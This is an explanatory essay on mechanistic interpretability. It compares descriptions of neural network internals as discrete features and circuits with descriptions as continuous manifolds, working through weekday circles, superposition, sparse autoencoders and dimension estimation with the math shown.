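# Continuous Geometry and Discrete Circuits in Mechanistic Interpretability

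## Features, circuits, manifolds and trajectories: what is being compared

Mechanistic interpretability is artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A neural network is in effect a very long formula that passes numbers through a series of layers to produce a prediction, such as the next word of a text. Researchers call the list of numbers at each layer an activation, and one can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Training adjusts the formula until its predictions are good, but nobody chooses what the numbers in the activations should stand for. Anyone who wants to explain the network must therefore first decide which objects to use in the explanation.

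Researchers describe the inside of a neural network in two ways. Some describe discrete parts, namely features (properties of the input that the network represents) and circuits (the connections through which features produce a behaviour). Others describe continuous shapes, namely manifolds (the curves and surfaces on which activations lie) and trajectories (the paths that activations trace).

The days of the week illustrate the difference. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched the activations of two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and found a group of directions in activation space that respond to days of the week. One can describe the group as a list, with one direction for Monday, another for Tuesday and so on. When Engels and colleagues plotted the activations together, the seven days fell in calendar order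 at the corners of a heptagon, so one can also describe the group as a single circle on which the angle gives the day.

Whether a model represents the days of the week as a circle or as seven unrelated directions matters when it has to compute with them, as in the prompt "Two days from Monday is". On a circle, adding two days means turning by two sevenths of a full turn, whatever the starting day. Seven unrelated directions allow no such rule, and a network that used them would need the equivalent of a table with 49 entries, one for each pairing of a day with a number from one to seven. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B both have the circle, but GPT-2 answers 8 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly, about what random guessing would give, while Mistral 7B answers 31. A plot of a geometric structure therefore does not show whether the network uses the structure or whether the structure only describes its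 activations.

### The parts of a transformer

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 Small). Every layer then adds something to that list. The running total at each token is the residual stream. If h is the residual stream at some point, a layer performs two additions, here without the rescaling steps that real models include:

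h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the activation at any depth equals the starting list of numbers plus everything the layers have added so far. Because the activation is a sum, researchers can isolate and study the contribution of any single part.

The attention step consists of several attention heads running in parallel, and these are the only parts that move information from one token to another. Each head has two sets of weights. The QK weights (for "query" and "key") compare the current token's activation with those of the tokens available to it and produce a score for each. A further step turns the scores into shares that add up to one, which determine how much the head draws from each token. The OV weights (for "output" and "value") determine what the head copies from those tokens into the residual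 stream. Engels and colleagues found an example of this movement in the weekday prompt, where information about the starting day moves from the word "Monday" to the last token at around layers 15 to 17.

The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on one token at a time. In its simplest form, it multiplies the residual stream by a matrix of weights, sets every negative result to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each number in the middle layer is a neuron. Because the zeroing applies to each neuron separately, the neurons are natural axes for describing that layer, whereas the residual stream has no such axes.

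### Directions, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Most neurons do not stand for one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore turned from neurons to directions. A direction assigns a fixed weight to each number in an activation, and the weighted sum measures how strongly the corresponding property is present. The best-known example comes from older work on word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen". The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space.

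A 768-dimensional space has at most 768 mutually orthogonal directions, and a language model surely represents more properties than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not quite orthogonal. The features then interfere slightly with each other, but this is tolerable as long as only a few features are present at once.

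If the hypothesis is right, one can try to recover the directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rebuilds each activation x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, the d's are the learned directions, and the f's say how strongly each direction is active. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and charges a penalty for activity, so that most of the f's end up at zero for any given input. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer with 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions. It helps to call one of these learned directions a dictionary feature, because it belongs to the measuring instrument, and to keep "feature" for a property that the network itself represents.

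Two directions could span the plane of the weekday circle, but Engels and colleagues argue that both would then have to be active for almost every day, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The dictionary does better by learning many directions around the circle, each active on its own stretch, an arrangement that researchers call tiling. We should therefore expect a sparse autoencoder to produce a list of weekday directions even if the network represents the week as a single circle, so the list alone is not evidence for seven separate parts.

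### Circuits, manifolds and trajectories

A circuit is a subgraph of the network, made up of nodes (attention heads, neurons or features) and the connections through which they produce some behaviour. In an early example from an image model, features that detect short lines feed into features that detect curves. Some circuits explain a behaviour across a set of inputs, while others trace a single input. An attribution graph is a diagram of the second kind, showing which dictionary features excited or inhibited which others on the way to the output for one prompt.

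A manifold is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional shape. Two different numbers describe its size. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to say where on the shape a point lies; the embedding dimension is the number of dimensions of the flat space that the shape occupies. For a quantity t, compare:

- a straight line, with points (t): intrinsic dimension one, embedding dimension one;
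- a circle, with points (cos t, sin t): intrinsic dimension one, embedding dimension two;
- a helix, with points (cos t, sin t, t): intrinsic dimension one, embedding dimension three.

One number locates a point on any of these curves. A plot of a helix can mislead, because the helix looks like a circle when viewed along its axis, with all its turns overlapping. GPT-2's learned vectors for token position form a helix. Some curves need more than the helix's three dimensions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a curve in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku that tracks the number of characters in a line of text and needs about six dimensions.

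A curve can be drawn through any seven points, so arranging the weekdays in a ring doesn't show that a model represents them as a continuous circle. Chris Olah suggested in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that if a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that counts in favour of a continuous representation. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral 7B with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and the activations shifted towards Sunday and Tuesday respectively. This is decent evidence that positions between the days are meaningful. It is weaker evidence for a smooth circle, because a simple mixture of the Monday and Tuesday directions would also fall between the two. Such mixtures would lie along the straight edges of a heptagon, which are hard to distinguish from the arcs of a circle in a plot because the middle of each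 edge is still at 90 percent of the radius.

A trajectory is the path that one input's activations follow from layer to layer or from one token to the next, whereas a manifold collects the activations of many inputs. Barez and colleagues trace the idea of a trajectory to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 tracked the internal states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word. He used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of points varies most. Researchers still use it to draw most pictures of activation geometry.

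### What "linear" means

Much of the dispute seems to be about whether representations are linear, and some of it can be resolved by defining "linear". In his talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch counts at least three distinct things that researchers have studied under that name. The senses that matter here differ as follows.

In the narrowest sense, a linear feature is one-dimensional, meaning that it is a single direction with a strength along it. The weekday circle is not linear in this sense, which is the sense Engels and colleagues use in their title.

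They also point out that the circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace of the activation space. In his note, Olah defends a related, arithmetic sense of linearity, in which features combine by addition and a more intense feature is a longer vector in the same direction. A circle can meet these conditions if each day is a ray from the centre and a stronger "Monday" sits further out along the Monday ray. Engels and colleagues found this pattern in the weekday activations, whose distance from the centre varies with intensity, so that the whole structure resembles a cone. Olah thinks the arithmetic sense is the one that matters. If features turn out to be multidimensional, most existing methods will still work with small changes, but if addition and scaling fail, researchers will have to rethink even how they interpret a network's weights.

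Finally, researchers call a quantity linear when a linear probe can read it. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, fitted to predict the quantity. A probe can succeed even when the quantity lies along a curve. Gurnee and colleagues fitted one to the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku and obtained an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect, although the counts lie on a twisting curve. The same can happen on the helix above, because its third coordinate is t itself. A probe can also fit poorly when the activation fully determines the quantity. On a full circle, a linear probe recovers the cosine of the angle exactly, but the angle itself jumps from 360 degrees back to zero. For points spread evenly around the circle, the best linear fit captures only about 61 percent of the angle's variance.

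The claim "the model represents weekdays linearly" can be true of a set of activations under one definition of "linear" and false under another. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) also warns that some principled definitions of "linear" allow curved geometry.

### What "feature" means

Researchers also disagree about what the word "feature" means. For Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, whose *Zoom In* (2020) set out the framework for the discrete approach, features correspond to directions, so the weekday circle involves several of them. Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns one or more numbers to some of the possible inputs, and they count the circle as a single two-dimensional feature. Barez and colleagues accept any geometric structure in activation space as a feature, provided that it predicts a concept and changing it changes the model's behaviour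 accordingly. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call any subspace a feature and leave open whether it means anything.

In the discussion of his post *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith argues that the linearity and interpretability of features are separate claims, and either could be true without the other. Finding that people can interpret dictionary features therefore does not confirm that the network stores everything as directions.

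These differences affect what a finding means. Someone who reports that "features explain the behaviour" may have shown that directions are enough to explain it, or may have counted circles as features from the start.

### Three positions

*Zoom In* states the discrete position most plainly: features are "the fundamental unit of neural networks", they correspond to directions, and weights connect them into circuits. It presents these as speculative claims. The article series *Thread* (Cammarata, Carter and colleagues, 2020) pursued them in image models before the programme moved on to language models. The best argument for the position is practical. Bricken and colleagues point out that the volume of a network's activation space grows exponentially with its dimension, and they see no way to search or enumerate such a space without breaking it into independent pieces that can be understood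 separately.

Researchers have not settled on what the units of a circuit should be. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders provide. If so, some circuits could be traced without a sparse autoencoder. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, an OpenAI team trained models with few connections and could trace their circuits down to single neurons. This shows that discrete circuits are possible, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary models, which are trained without that constraint.

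Geiger, Lubana, Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire argue that geometry is the missing half of an explanation of neural networks. They compare a network to a computer program, in which operations act on data structures. They say interpretability has made progress on the operations but neglected the structures, which is like trying to work out how a laptop sorts numbers without knowing what bits are. Their demonstration uses a small model that predicts the next frame in a video of a car in a valley. The model's activations for different car positions form a curve. Moving an activation along this curve made the predicted car roll smoothly over the hill, but moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve garbled the picture or made the car jump.

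Goodfire objects that sparse autoencoders "shatter" such curves. In a language model, it found a curve of words that roughly rhyme with "-ore", and 23 dictionary features that reconstruct it. The automatic labels for those features include "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and "Legal opinion party labels", and none mentions rhyme. The example is striking, but the labels may be partly at fault, and Goodfire reports steering along the curve only in the car example. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry* still calls discrete methods a useful tool, and concedes that finding manifolds is "only half the battle" because one must also know how the network computes over them.

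Gurnee, Ameisen, Batson and colleagues at Anthropic take the two descriptions to be "dual lenses on the same underlying object". In their study of line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten dictionary features tile the curve of character counts, and one can follow the computation either as interactions between features or as movements of the curve. They argue that an account in terms of many small features may be true but needlessly complicated, and they call the excess a complexity tax. They also credit the discrete method with the discovery. Their first attempts used probes without features and went badly because they did not know which quantities to look for.

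Gurnee and colleagues make a limited duality claim. They say that features and their interactions can *sometimes* be restated as manifolds and transformations, and they relied on features alone for the parts of the task that involve word meaning. If two descriptions are equivalent, the question of which one the network "really" uses has no answer. The question is still meaningful where two descriptions lead to different expectations, for instance about what happens at a point between two features.

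### Four tests of use

Joshi and colleagues borrow a ladder from the theory of causation that separates evidence of association, evidence from intervention, and claims about what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on the next. This suggests four progressively stricter tests of whether a network uses a shape.

A shape passes the *reading test* if the quantity can be read from it. This is the easiest test to pass, and passing it shows only association. Goodfire attributes the circle of months in language models to the fact that neighbouring months occur in similar contexts. A network could inherit this arrangement from its data without ever using rotations to compute, so there is good reason to expect shapes that no later layer uses. On the discrete side, a label that predicts when a dictionary feature is active is also only evidence of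 association, and Joshi and colleagues cite work in which such labels scored well even on random structure.

The *steering test* checks whether moving an activation along the shape changes behaviour in the way the shape predicts. Engels and colleagues replaced the weekday's point on the circle with another day's point and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average value. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The plane clearly matters to the computation, but it is less clear that the circle does, because one would make the same swap if the plane held seven separate directions. They therefore also tried points at other angles and distances from the centre, and concluded that the angle encodes the day. This does not settle the question, because a mechanism that picked the closest of seven evenly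 spaced directions would also divide the plane by angle.

The *weights test* partly closes that gap by requiring researchers to identify weights that act on the shape as a whole. For the weekdays, they would need to find the heads or neurons that rotate the circle by the number of days in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads of this kind, whose QK weights rotate one counting curve into alignment with another. This evidence is harder to get than a steering result, but it bears directly on whether the network uses the shape, because the network computes with its weights.

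The *economy test* compares the geometric description with its discrete rival on how much each predicts, or on how briefly each describes the same behaviour. One rotation rule, for example, is shorter than 49 table entries. Prediction is the more demanding criterion. After finding one of the rotating heads, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted from the geometry that there must be others. A description can be short because it leaves things out, so brevity counts only between descriptions that account for the behaviour equally well. A circle that predicts Mistral 7B's 31 correct answers should also help explain the model's 18 wrong ones.

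## Theory: when a network should use a line, a curve or separate directions

A theory of representation starts from assumptions about the data and the space a network has available, and derives which arrangement of activations would give the lowest training error. Some theories predict separate directions and others predict circles or winding curves, mostly because they make different assumptions about which features occur together.

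### Rare and independent features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a network that is about as small as it can be while still showing superposition. Its input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The network squeezes the list into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

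h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction wᵢ for feature i, b is a list of constants, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The training error gives more weight to more important features.

Without the ReLU, such a network does best by giving each of the m most important features its own dimension and dropping the rest. Representing one more feature would reduce the error on that feature, but its direction would overlap with others, and every overlap wᵢ·wⱼ makes one feature leak into the reconstruction of another. Elhage and colleagues show that in a linear network this interference always cancels the gain.

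The ReLU changes the result because it sets negative leakage to zero. Suppose two features share one dimension, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. If only the first feature is present, at full strength, then h = 1 and the raw outputs are 1 and −1. The ReLU turns these into 1 and 0, which reconstructs the input perfectly. If both features are present at full strength, they cancel and the network outputs zero for each. When S is 0.9, both features are present in only 1 percent of inputs and exactly one is present in 18 percent, so the benefit of sharing a dimension usually outweighs the errors.

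Elhage and colleagues then gave the network five features and two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. At S = 0.8 it stored four features as two opposed pairs, and at S = 0.9 it stored all five as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes the same model's regimes by r, the effective number of features it represents. Up to r = m, the directions can all be orthogonal. When r is between m and n, the directions must overlap and some features are still missing. At r = n, the network represents every feature.

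This is the main theoretical argument for separate directions, and it extends to large networks because the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But the pentagon also shows how a plot can mislead. Its five features are independent, so their order around the pentagon is meaningless, and no input has a value "between" two of them. A ring of weekdays is more informative only because the days appear in calendar order. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of the tidy geometry they found is specific to the toy model.

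### Features that occur together

Features in real text are far from independent: a passage that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, asked what this does to the same kind of network. If fᵢ is the strength of feature i, the network's estimate of it, before the ReLU, is

|wᵢ|²fᵢ + Σ(wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ

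where the sum runs over all the other features. If the features are independent, the sum is noise, and the network does best to keep the overlaps small or negative. If feature j tends to be present whenever feature i is, the sum contains evidence about feature i, and a positive overlap improves the estimate.

Overlap also reduces the sum of the squared weights, which many training methods penalize through weight decay. Storing d features with the ReLU as a filter takes d directions of roughly unit length, so the squared weights add up to about d. If the network keeps only the m main axes along which the features vary, the squared weights add up to m.

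Prieto and colleagues trained networks on twelve features with cyclic correlations, like those between months. Networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Those with six to ten used the opposed pairs that Elhage and colleagues had found, and those with twelve gave each feature its own dimension. The data had the same cyclic structure throughout, so the arrangement depended on the number of dimensions.

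They then trained a network to record which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia text, using 1,000 dimensions. The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" on December's side. To reconstruct some words, the network relied almost entirely on other words in the input. It could barely reconstruct "Beatles" alone, but did much better when words such as the band members' surnames were also present. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, but 4,073 others needed the nonlinear filter. One network can therefore use both arrangements at once, so it seems unwise to ask whether a network is discrete or continuous without specifying which features.

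*Spectral Superposition* (2026) draws a related distinction between incidental interference, which comes from a shortage of space, and structural interference, which exists because concepts are related. Its example has five features, some for a hand game and some for a coin. The features in each group share a subspace, and the two subspaces are orthogonal. A method that extracts only a list of five directions misses the grouping.

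### From word counts to waves

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the shapes directly from word counts. They work with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that simple models such as word2vec learn from which words appear near each other. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j appear together. The models approximately learn the main axes of a table M whose entries are

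Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

An entry is positive if two words occur together more often than chance would predict.

The key assumption is translation symmetry, which means that for a group of words such as the months, the entry for two words depends only on how far apart they are. January and March, for example, have the same entry as June and August. Karkada and colleagues found that this assumption holds well in real text, and that the association decays roughly exponentially with distance.

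For any table of this kind on a closed cycle, the main axes are sine and cosine waves. A word at position x on the cycle gets the coordinates

a₁cos(k₁x), a₁sin(k₁x), a₂cos(k₂x), a₂sin(k₂x), …

where the first pair goes round once per cycle, the second pair twice, and so on. With exponential decay, the amplitudes a₁, a₂, … shrink as the waves get faster. A plot of the two largest components therefore shows a circle, and a plot of three shows a circle with ripples. For a sequence with two ends, such as the years of a century, the same reasoning gives an open curve, and for places on a map it gives slow waves across the territory.

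Linear probes do well on curved representations because several waves together can approximate a straight line better than one wave can. With one wave, a probe captures 61 percent of the angle's variance. A second wave raises this to 76 percent, and a third to 83 percent.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) generalises the argument from cycles to other symmetries. If the statistics of a set of words stay the same under rotations of a sphere, as they might for objects in the night sky, the predicted embedding is spherical.

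### Seven weekdays worked in full

The calculation for the seven days of the week is small enough to do by hand. Suppose each day has similarity 1 to itself, 0.5 to the day before and the day after, and 0 to the other four days. These numbers are invented, but they have the required symmetry. We need to find seven points whose dot products equal these similarities.

To do so, one looks for the eigenvectors of the table of similarities. An eigenvector here is a pattern of seven numbers, one for each day, that the table only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Number the days j = 0 to 6 and try the wave cos(jα), with α = 2πk/7 so that it fits k times into the week. The table replaces each day's number with the number itself plus half of each neighbour's:

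cos(jα) + ½cos(jα + α) + ½cos(jα − α) = (1 + cos α) cos(jα)

The similarity matrix multiplies the wave by 1 + cos(2πk/7), so that is the wave's eigenvalue, and the matching sine wave has the same one. The eigenvalue is 2 for k = 0, which occurs once, and 1.62, 0.78 and 0.10 for k = 1, 2 and 3, which each occur twice. The seven eigenvalues add up to 7, the sum of the seven self-similarities. Each day's coordinates are its entries in the unit-length eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue.

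The k = 0 pattern is the same for every day, so it only shifts the whole group away from the origin, and principal component analysis removes it by centring the data. The remaining variance totals 5. The two patterns in the top pair contribute about 1.62 each and 3.25 together, which is 65 percent of the total. They place the seven days in calendar order around a circle. The next pair holds 31 percent and the last pair 4 percent. Along a third axis, taken from the second pair, the ring of days rises and falls twice as it goes round.

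The circle came only from the similarity between adjacent days. If all the days had similarity 0 to each other, every eigenvalue would be 1 and each of the three pairs of eigenvectors would hold a third of the variance, so no plane would stand out.

### Ringing

A network with few dimensions available may keep only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The table below gives the resulting similarity between two days, rescaled so that every day has similarity 1 to itself.

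| Days apart | All seven eigenvectors | Top five | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.02 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.18 |

Adjacent days become hard to tell apart with three eigenvectors but are nearly as distinct as before with five. With five, however, the similarity drops slightly below zero and comes back up, a pattern Gurnee and colleagues call ringing, a term from signal processing. It appears because a few slow waves cannot add up to the narrow peak in the original similarities without leaving ripples on either side.

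In a week the effect is tiny, because the discarded pair was small to begin with. It grows when there are many values and each is similar only to its closest neighbours. In the extreme case the top five eigenvalues are almost equal, and the similarity between two points at an angle θ on the circle is

(1 + 2cos θ + 2cos 2θ) / 5

The similarity between two points on the circle falls to zero when they are 72 degrees apart, reaches −0.25 at about 104 degrees, and rises to 0.2 at 180 degrees. Gurnee and colleagues found this kind of rise and fall, called ringing, when they projected a circle of 150 points onto five eigenvectors. They also simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere. Each point attracted its six closest neighbours on each side and repelled all the others, and the points settled into a rippled curve.

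Someone who studies the same activations as a list of directions would describe the ripples as interference between features. According to Chris Olah's note for Anthropic, the ripples may matter in practice because the later components of a manifold may keep nearby values apart, even when the first few make a clean picture and the rest look like noise. In the weekday example, the second pair lowers the similarity of adjacent days from 0.77 to 0.54.

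### Why one dimension is too few and one per value too many

If a network represents a count from 1 to 150 along a single line, neighbouring counts need some minimum spacing to stay distinguishable despite noise, so the vector for 150 must be about 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Gurnee and colleagues note that this range is awkward for a transformer, which repeatedly rescales its activations to a standard length and so removes much of the difference.

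Giving each count its own dimension uses 150 dimensions to represent a single number. It also places every pair of counts equally far apart, so mistaking 42 for 43 is as large an error as mistaking 42 for 140.

A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise between saving dimensions and keeping neighbouring values apart. If 150 points are evenly spaced on a flat circle of radius 1, neighbours are 0.042 apart. Spreading each vector's length equally over the first three waves takes six dimensions and increases the gap to 0.09. It also causes ringing, which makes the vectors for some distant counts slightly similar. The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has about six dimensions, is a compromise of this kind.

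*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives another reason for a curve to bend. A network's layers consist largely of weighted sums, and a weighted sum of the coordinates of a short arc can return the value z but not, say, z². If the curve also has a coordinate proportional to z², the next layer can read z² directly too. In the paper's construction, a curve on a sphere that makes every polynomial up to order p readable occupies p + 2 dimensions. Unlike the earlier arguments, this one assumes that later layers need those functions of z.

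### When a curve counts as one feature

Engels and colleagues offer a test of whether a set of points, such as a curve, is a single multidimensional feature or several simpler ones. A feature is reducible if one can rotate and shift its axes so that it splits in either of two ways, and irreducible otherwise. It is separable if the two parts are statistically independent, as in their example of the latitude and longitude of places. It is a mixture if its points fall into two groups that never overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions than the whole, as with breeds of dog that each lie on their own axis.

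A continuous circle passes the test. Its two coordinates are not independent under any rotation of the axes, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other, and any straight line contains a zero fraction of its points. Seven exact points, one for each day of the week, would fail, because a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the data, which counts as a lower-dimensional group. Engels and colleagues therefore use two graded scores in practice. The first is the smallest amount of information that the two coordinates share under any rotation, and the second is the largest fraction of points that fits in a thin band.

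Whether a feature is irreducible also depends on how many dimensions the network has for it. If each weekday has its own axis, the weekdays are a mixture, like the dog breeds, but if all seven have to fit in a plane, they come close to an irreducible circle. Engels and colleagues use irreducibility to revise the superposition hypothesis. In their version, activations are sums of many sparse, irreducible features in nearly orthogonal subspaces, which can be single directions, planes or larger spaces.

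Olah is less strict about the choice. If each point on a manifold is a ray, as in his arithmetic sense of linearity, the manifold is something like an infinite family of one-dimensional features, so a list of directions can always describe it. The list is unnatural because no particular set of rays is special on a continuous curve.

Modell and colleagues go further and ask what distances along the curve mean. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance d between them, for example hues with the angle between them on the colour wheel. They make two assumptions. The first is that values and directions in activation space correspond one to one and continuously, which already implies that a cycle of values becomes a closed loop. The second is that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the two directions is a decreasing function g of d². The squared gap between two unit vectors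 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so for small distances

gap² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d²

Each small step along the curve is thus proportional to the corresponding step between values, so any path along the curve is √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the corresponding path through the values. If the assumptions hold, measuring along the curve recovers the distances within a concept. The second assumption has to be local because, with ringing, several different distances can have the same cosine similarity.

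Modell and colleagues tested this on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 Small. The years lay along the curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart, so the distances did not match the number of years between them. The match became close, with a correlation of 0.99, when they measured time as the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 came out. A logarithmic scale is plausible, but they adopted it after the ordinary one had failed. Nearly any smooth curve would pass this test if researchers could define distance afterwards as length along the curve, so the theory is most informative when they fix the distance in advance. In a text-embedding model from OpenAI, dates of the year passed with the ordinary calendar distance and a correlation of 0.97.

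### Shapes that no layer uses

The simple word embedding models in which Karkada and colleagues proved their results learn one list of numbers for each word. They have no later layers, and nothing in them adds months or counts days, but they still arrange the months in a rippled circle. Modell and colleagues explain such bends by the needs of later layers. Since the bends can also appear without later layers, finding them in a language model is not evidence for that explanation.

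When Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are seasonal, and each month's associations with these words are enough to place it in the year. A network can therefore apparently learn the circular order of the months from text about holidays and the weather, even if the months never appear together.

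Shapes can also arise from a task. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to answer questions such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver. No pair of cities occurred more than once in the data, so there were no correlations to copy, but the learned vectors for the cities still contained a map of the United States. When the researchers kept only the map coordinates, accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent. When they removed those coordinates instead, it fell to 22 percent, about what guessing among four quadrants would give. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape matches the correlations in the data. If it doesn't, it probably arose from the task.

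This check is often inconclusive for language models, because the calendar is both a pattern in the text and a subject of questions. The theory was developed for word embeddings, and Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that language models adapt their representations to context in ways it does not cover. Even if it applied fully to language models, it would predict a circle of weekdays in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, which presumably learned from text with similar calendar statistics. It would not predict that only one of them can work out what day comes two days after Monday.

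## Observation: the dimension, shape and path of activations

To measure the shape of activations, researchers start with a table in which each row is the activation for one input. At one layer of GPT-2 Small, each row has 768 numbers. Since people can't picture 768 dimensions, researchers either reduce the table to a single number, such as its dimension, or project it onto two or three axes and plot it. Both approaches discard most of the table, and different methods keep different parts. For example, two ways of counting dimensions gave about 200 and about 18 on the same layer of an image network.

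### Counting directions

Principal component analysis first subtracts the average activation from every row. It then finds the directions of greatest variation one at a time, each at right angles to those before it. Each direction has a variance λ, which measures how widely the points spread along it. A plot of the first two directions keeps as much of the variance as any two-dimensional projection can.

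The participation ratio turns the variances into a count of dimensions:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃² + …)

If k directions share the variance equally and the others have none, the participation ratio is k. Evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 have a variance of ½ along each of two axes, so their ratio is 1 / (¼ + ¼) = 2, although the circle's intrinsic dimension is 1. The ratio is therefore closer to an embedding dimension than to the intrinsic dimension, with each direction weighted by its variance.

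In the worked example of the seven weekdays, the variances were 1.62, 0.78 and 0.10, each occurring twice. The participation ratio is therefore 25 / 6.5, or about 3.8, even though one coordinate is enough to order the points. For seven unrelated days, the ratio would be 6. It also depends on the scale of the axes. Stretching a circle tenfold along one axis lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.02, although the points still form a closed loop.

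### Counting with neighbours

TwoNN (for "two nearest neighbours") estimates dimension from the distances between points and ignores directions. For each point, it computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, where r₁ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and r₂ is the distance to the second nearest. It then finds the dimension d that makes the observed ratios most likely. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) applied TwoNN to image networks.

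The ratios depend on d because the number of points within a distance r grows as r to the power d. Suppose we know that a point's second neighbour is at distance r₂. The first neighbour could be anywhere within that distance, and the chance that it is more than m times closer is

P(μ > m) = 1 / mᵈ

On a curve, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first in half of all cases. On a surface this happens in a quarter of cases, and in ten dimensions in about one case in a thousand. The logarithm of μ averages 1/d, so for N points the estimate is

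d ≈ N / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_N)

TwoNN assumes only that the density of points is roughly constant out to each point's second-nearest neighbour. Bending on a larger scale doesn't affect the estimate, so with enough points TwoNN gives a dimension of 1 for a line, a circle or a helix.

The estimator works less well in high dimensions, where all neighbours are almost equally far away. A typical ratio is about 1.05 when d is 20 and 1.01 when d is 100, and Ansuini and colleagues treat any estimate above about 20 as a lower bound. They also check each estimate by discarding part of the data at random, which increases the distances between neighbours. If the estimate changes a lot, the data have no single dimension.

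That check matters because most real data look different at different scales. A curve with a little noise around it looks like a curve from a distance and like a high-dimensional cloud up close, so collecting more data can raise the estimated dimension. The estimate can also be too low. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) notes that if one coordinate of a many-dimensional manifold is multiplied by a large factor, the measured dimension falls to one, because the points are then so far apart along that coordinate that a finite sample looks like a line.

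### Dimension from layer to layer

Ansuini and colleagues estimated the dimension of activations in 14 networks that classify photographs, using 500 images from each of the seven largest categories in the ImageNet collection. The estimated dimension rose in the early layers and then fell. In two of the three families of networks, its peak value was between 100 and 120. In the last hidden layer, measured on about 2,000 images from all categories, it ranged from about 12 to about 25. Networks with a lower dimension in that layer tended to make fewer mistakes on new images, and the correlation between dimension and error rate was 0.94.

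Ansuini and colleagues found that it took about 200 principal components to capture 90 percent of the variance in the last hidden layer of VGG-16, but TwoNN gave a dimension of about 18. To test whether curvature explained the gap, they generated random points with the same variances and correlations as the activations but no other structure. TwoNN gave a dimension about a hundred times higher for these points, and the estimate kept growing as they sampled more points. This is good evidence that the activations lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the flat space around it.

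In an untrained network the TwoNN profile was nearly flat, so the rise and fall in dimension came from training. When a network was trained on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, the dimension grew towards the output instead of shrinking. The number of principal components had much the same profile in trained and untrained networks.

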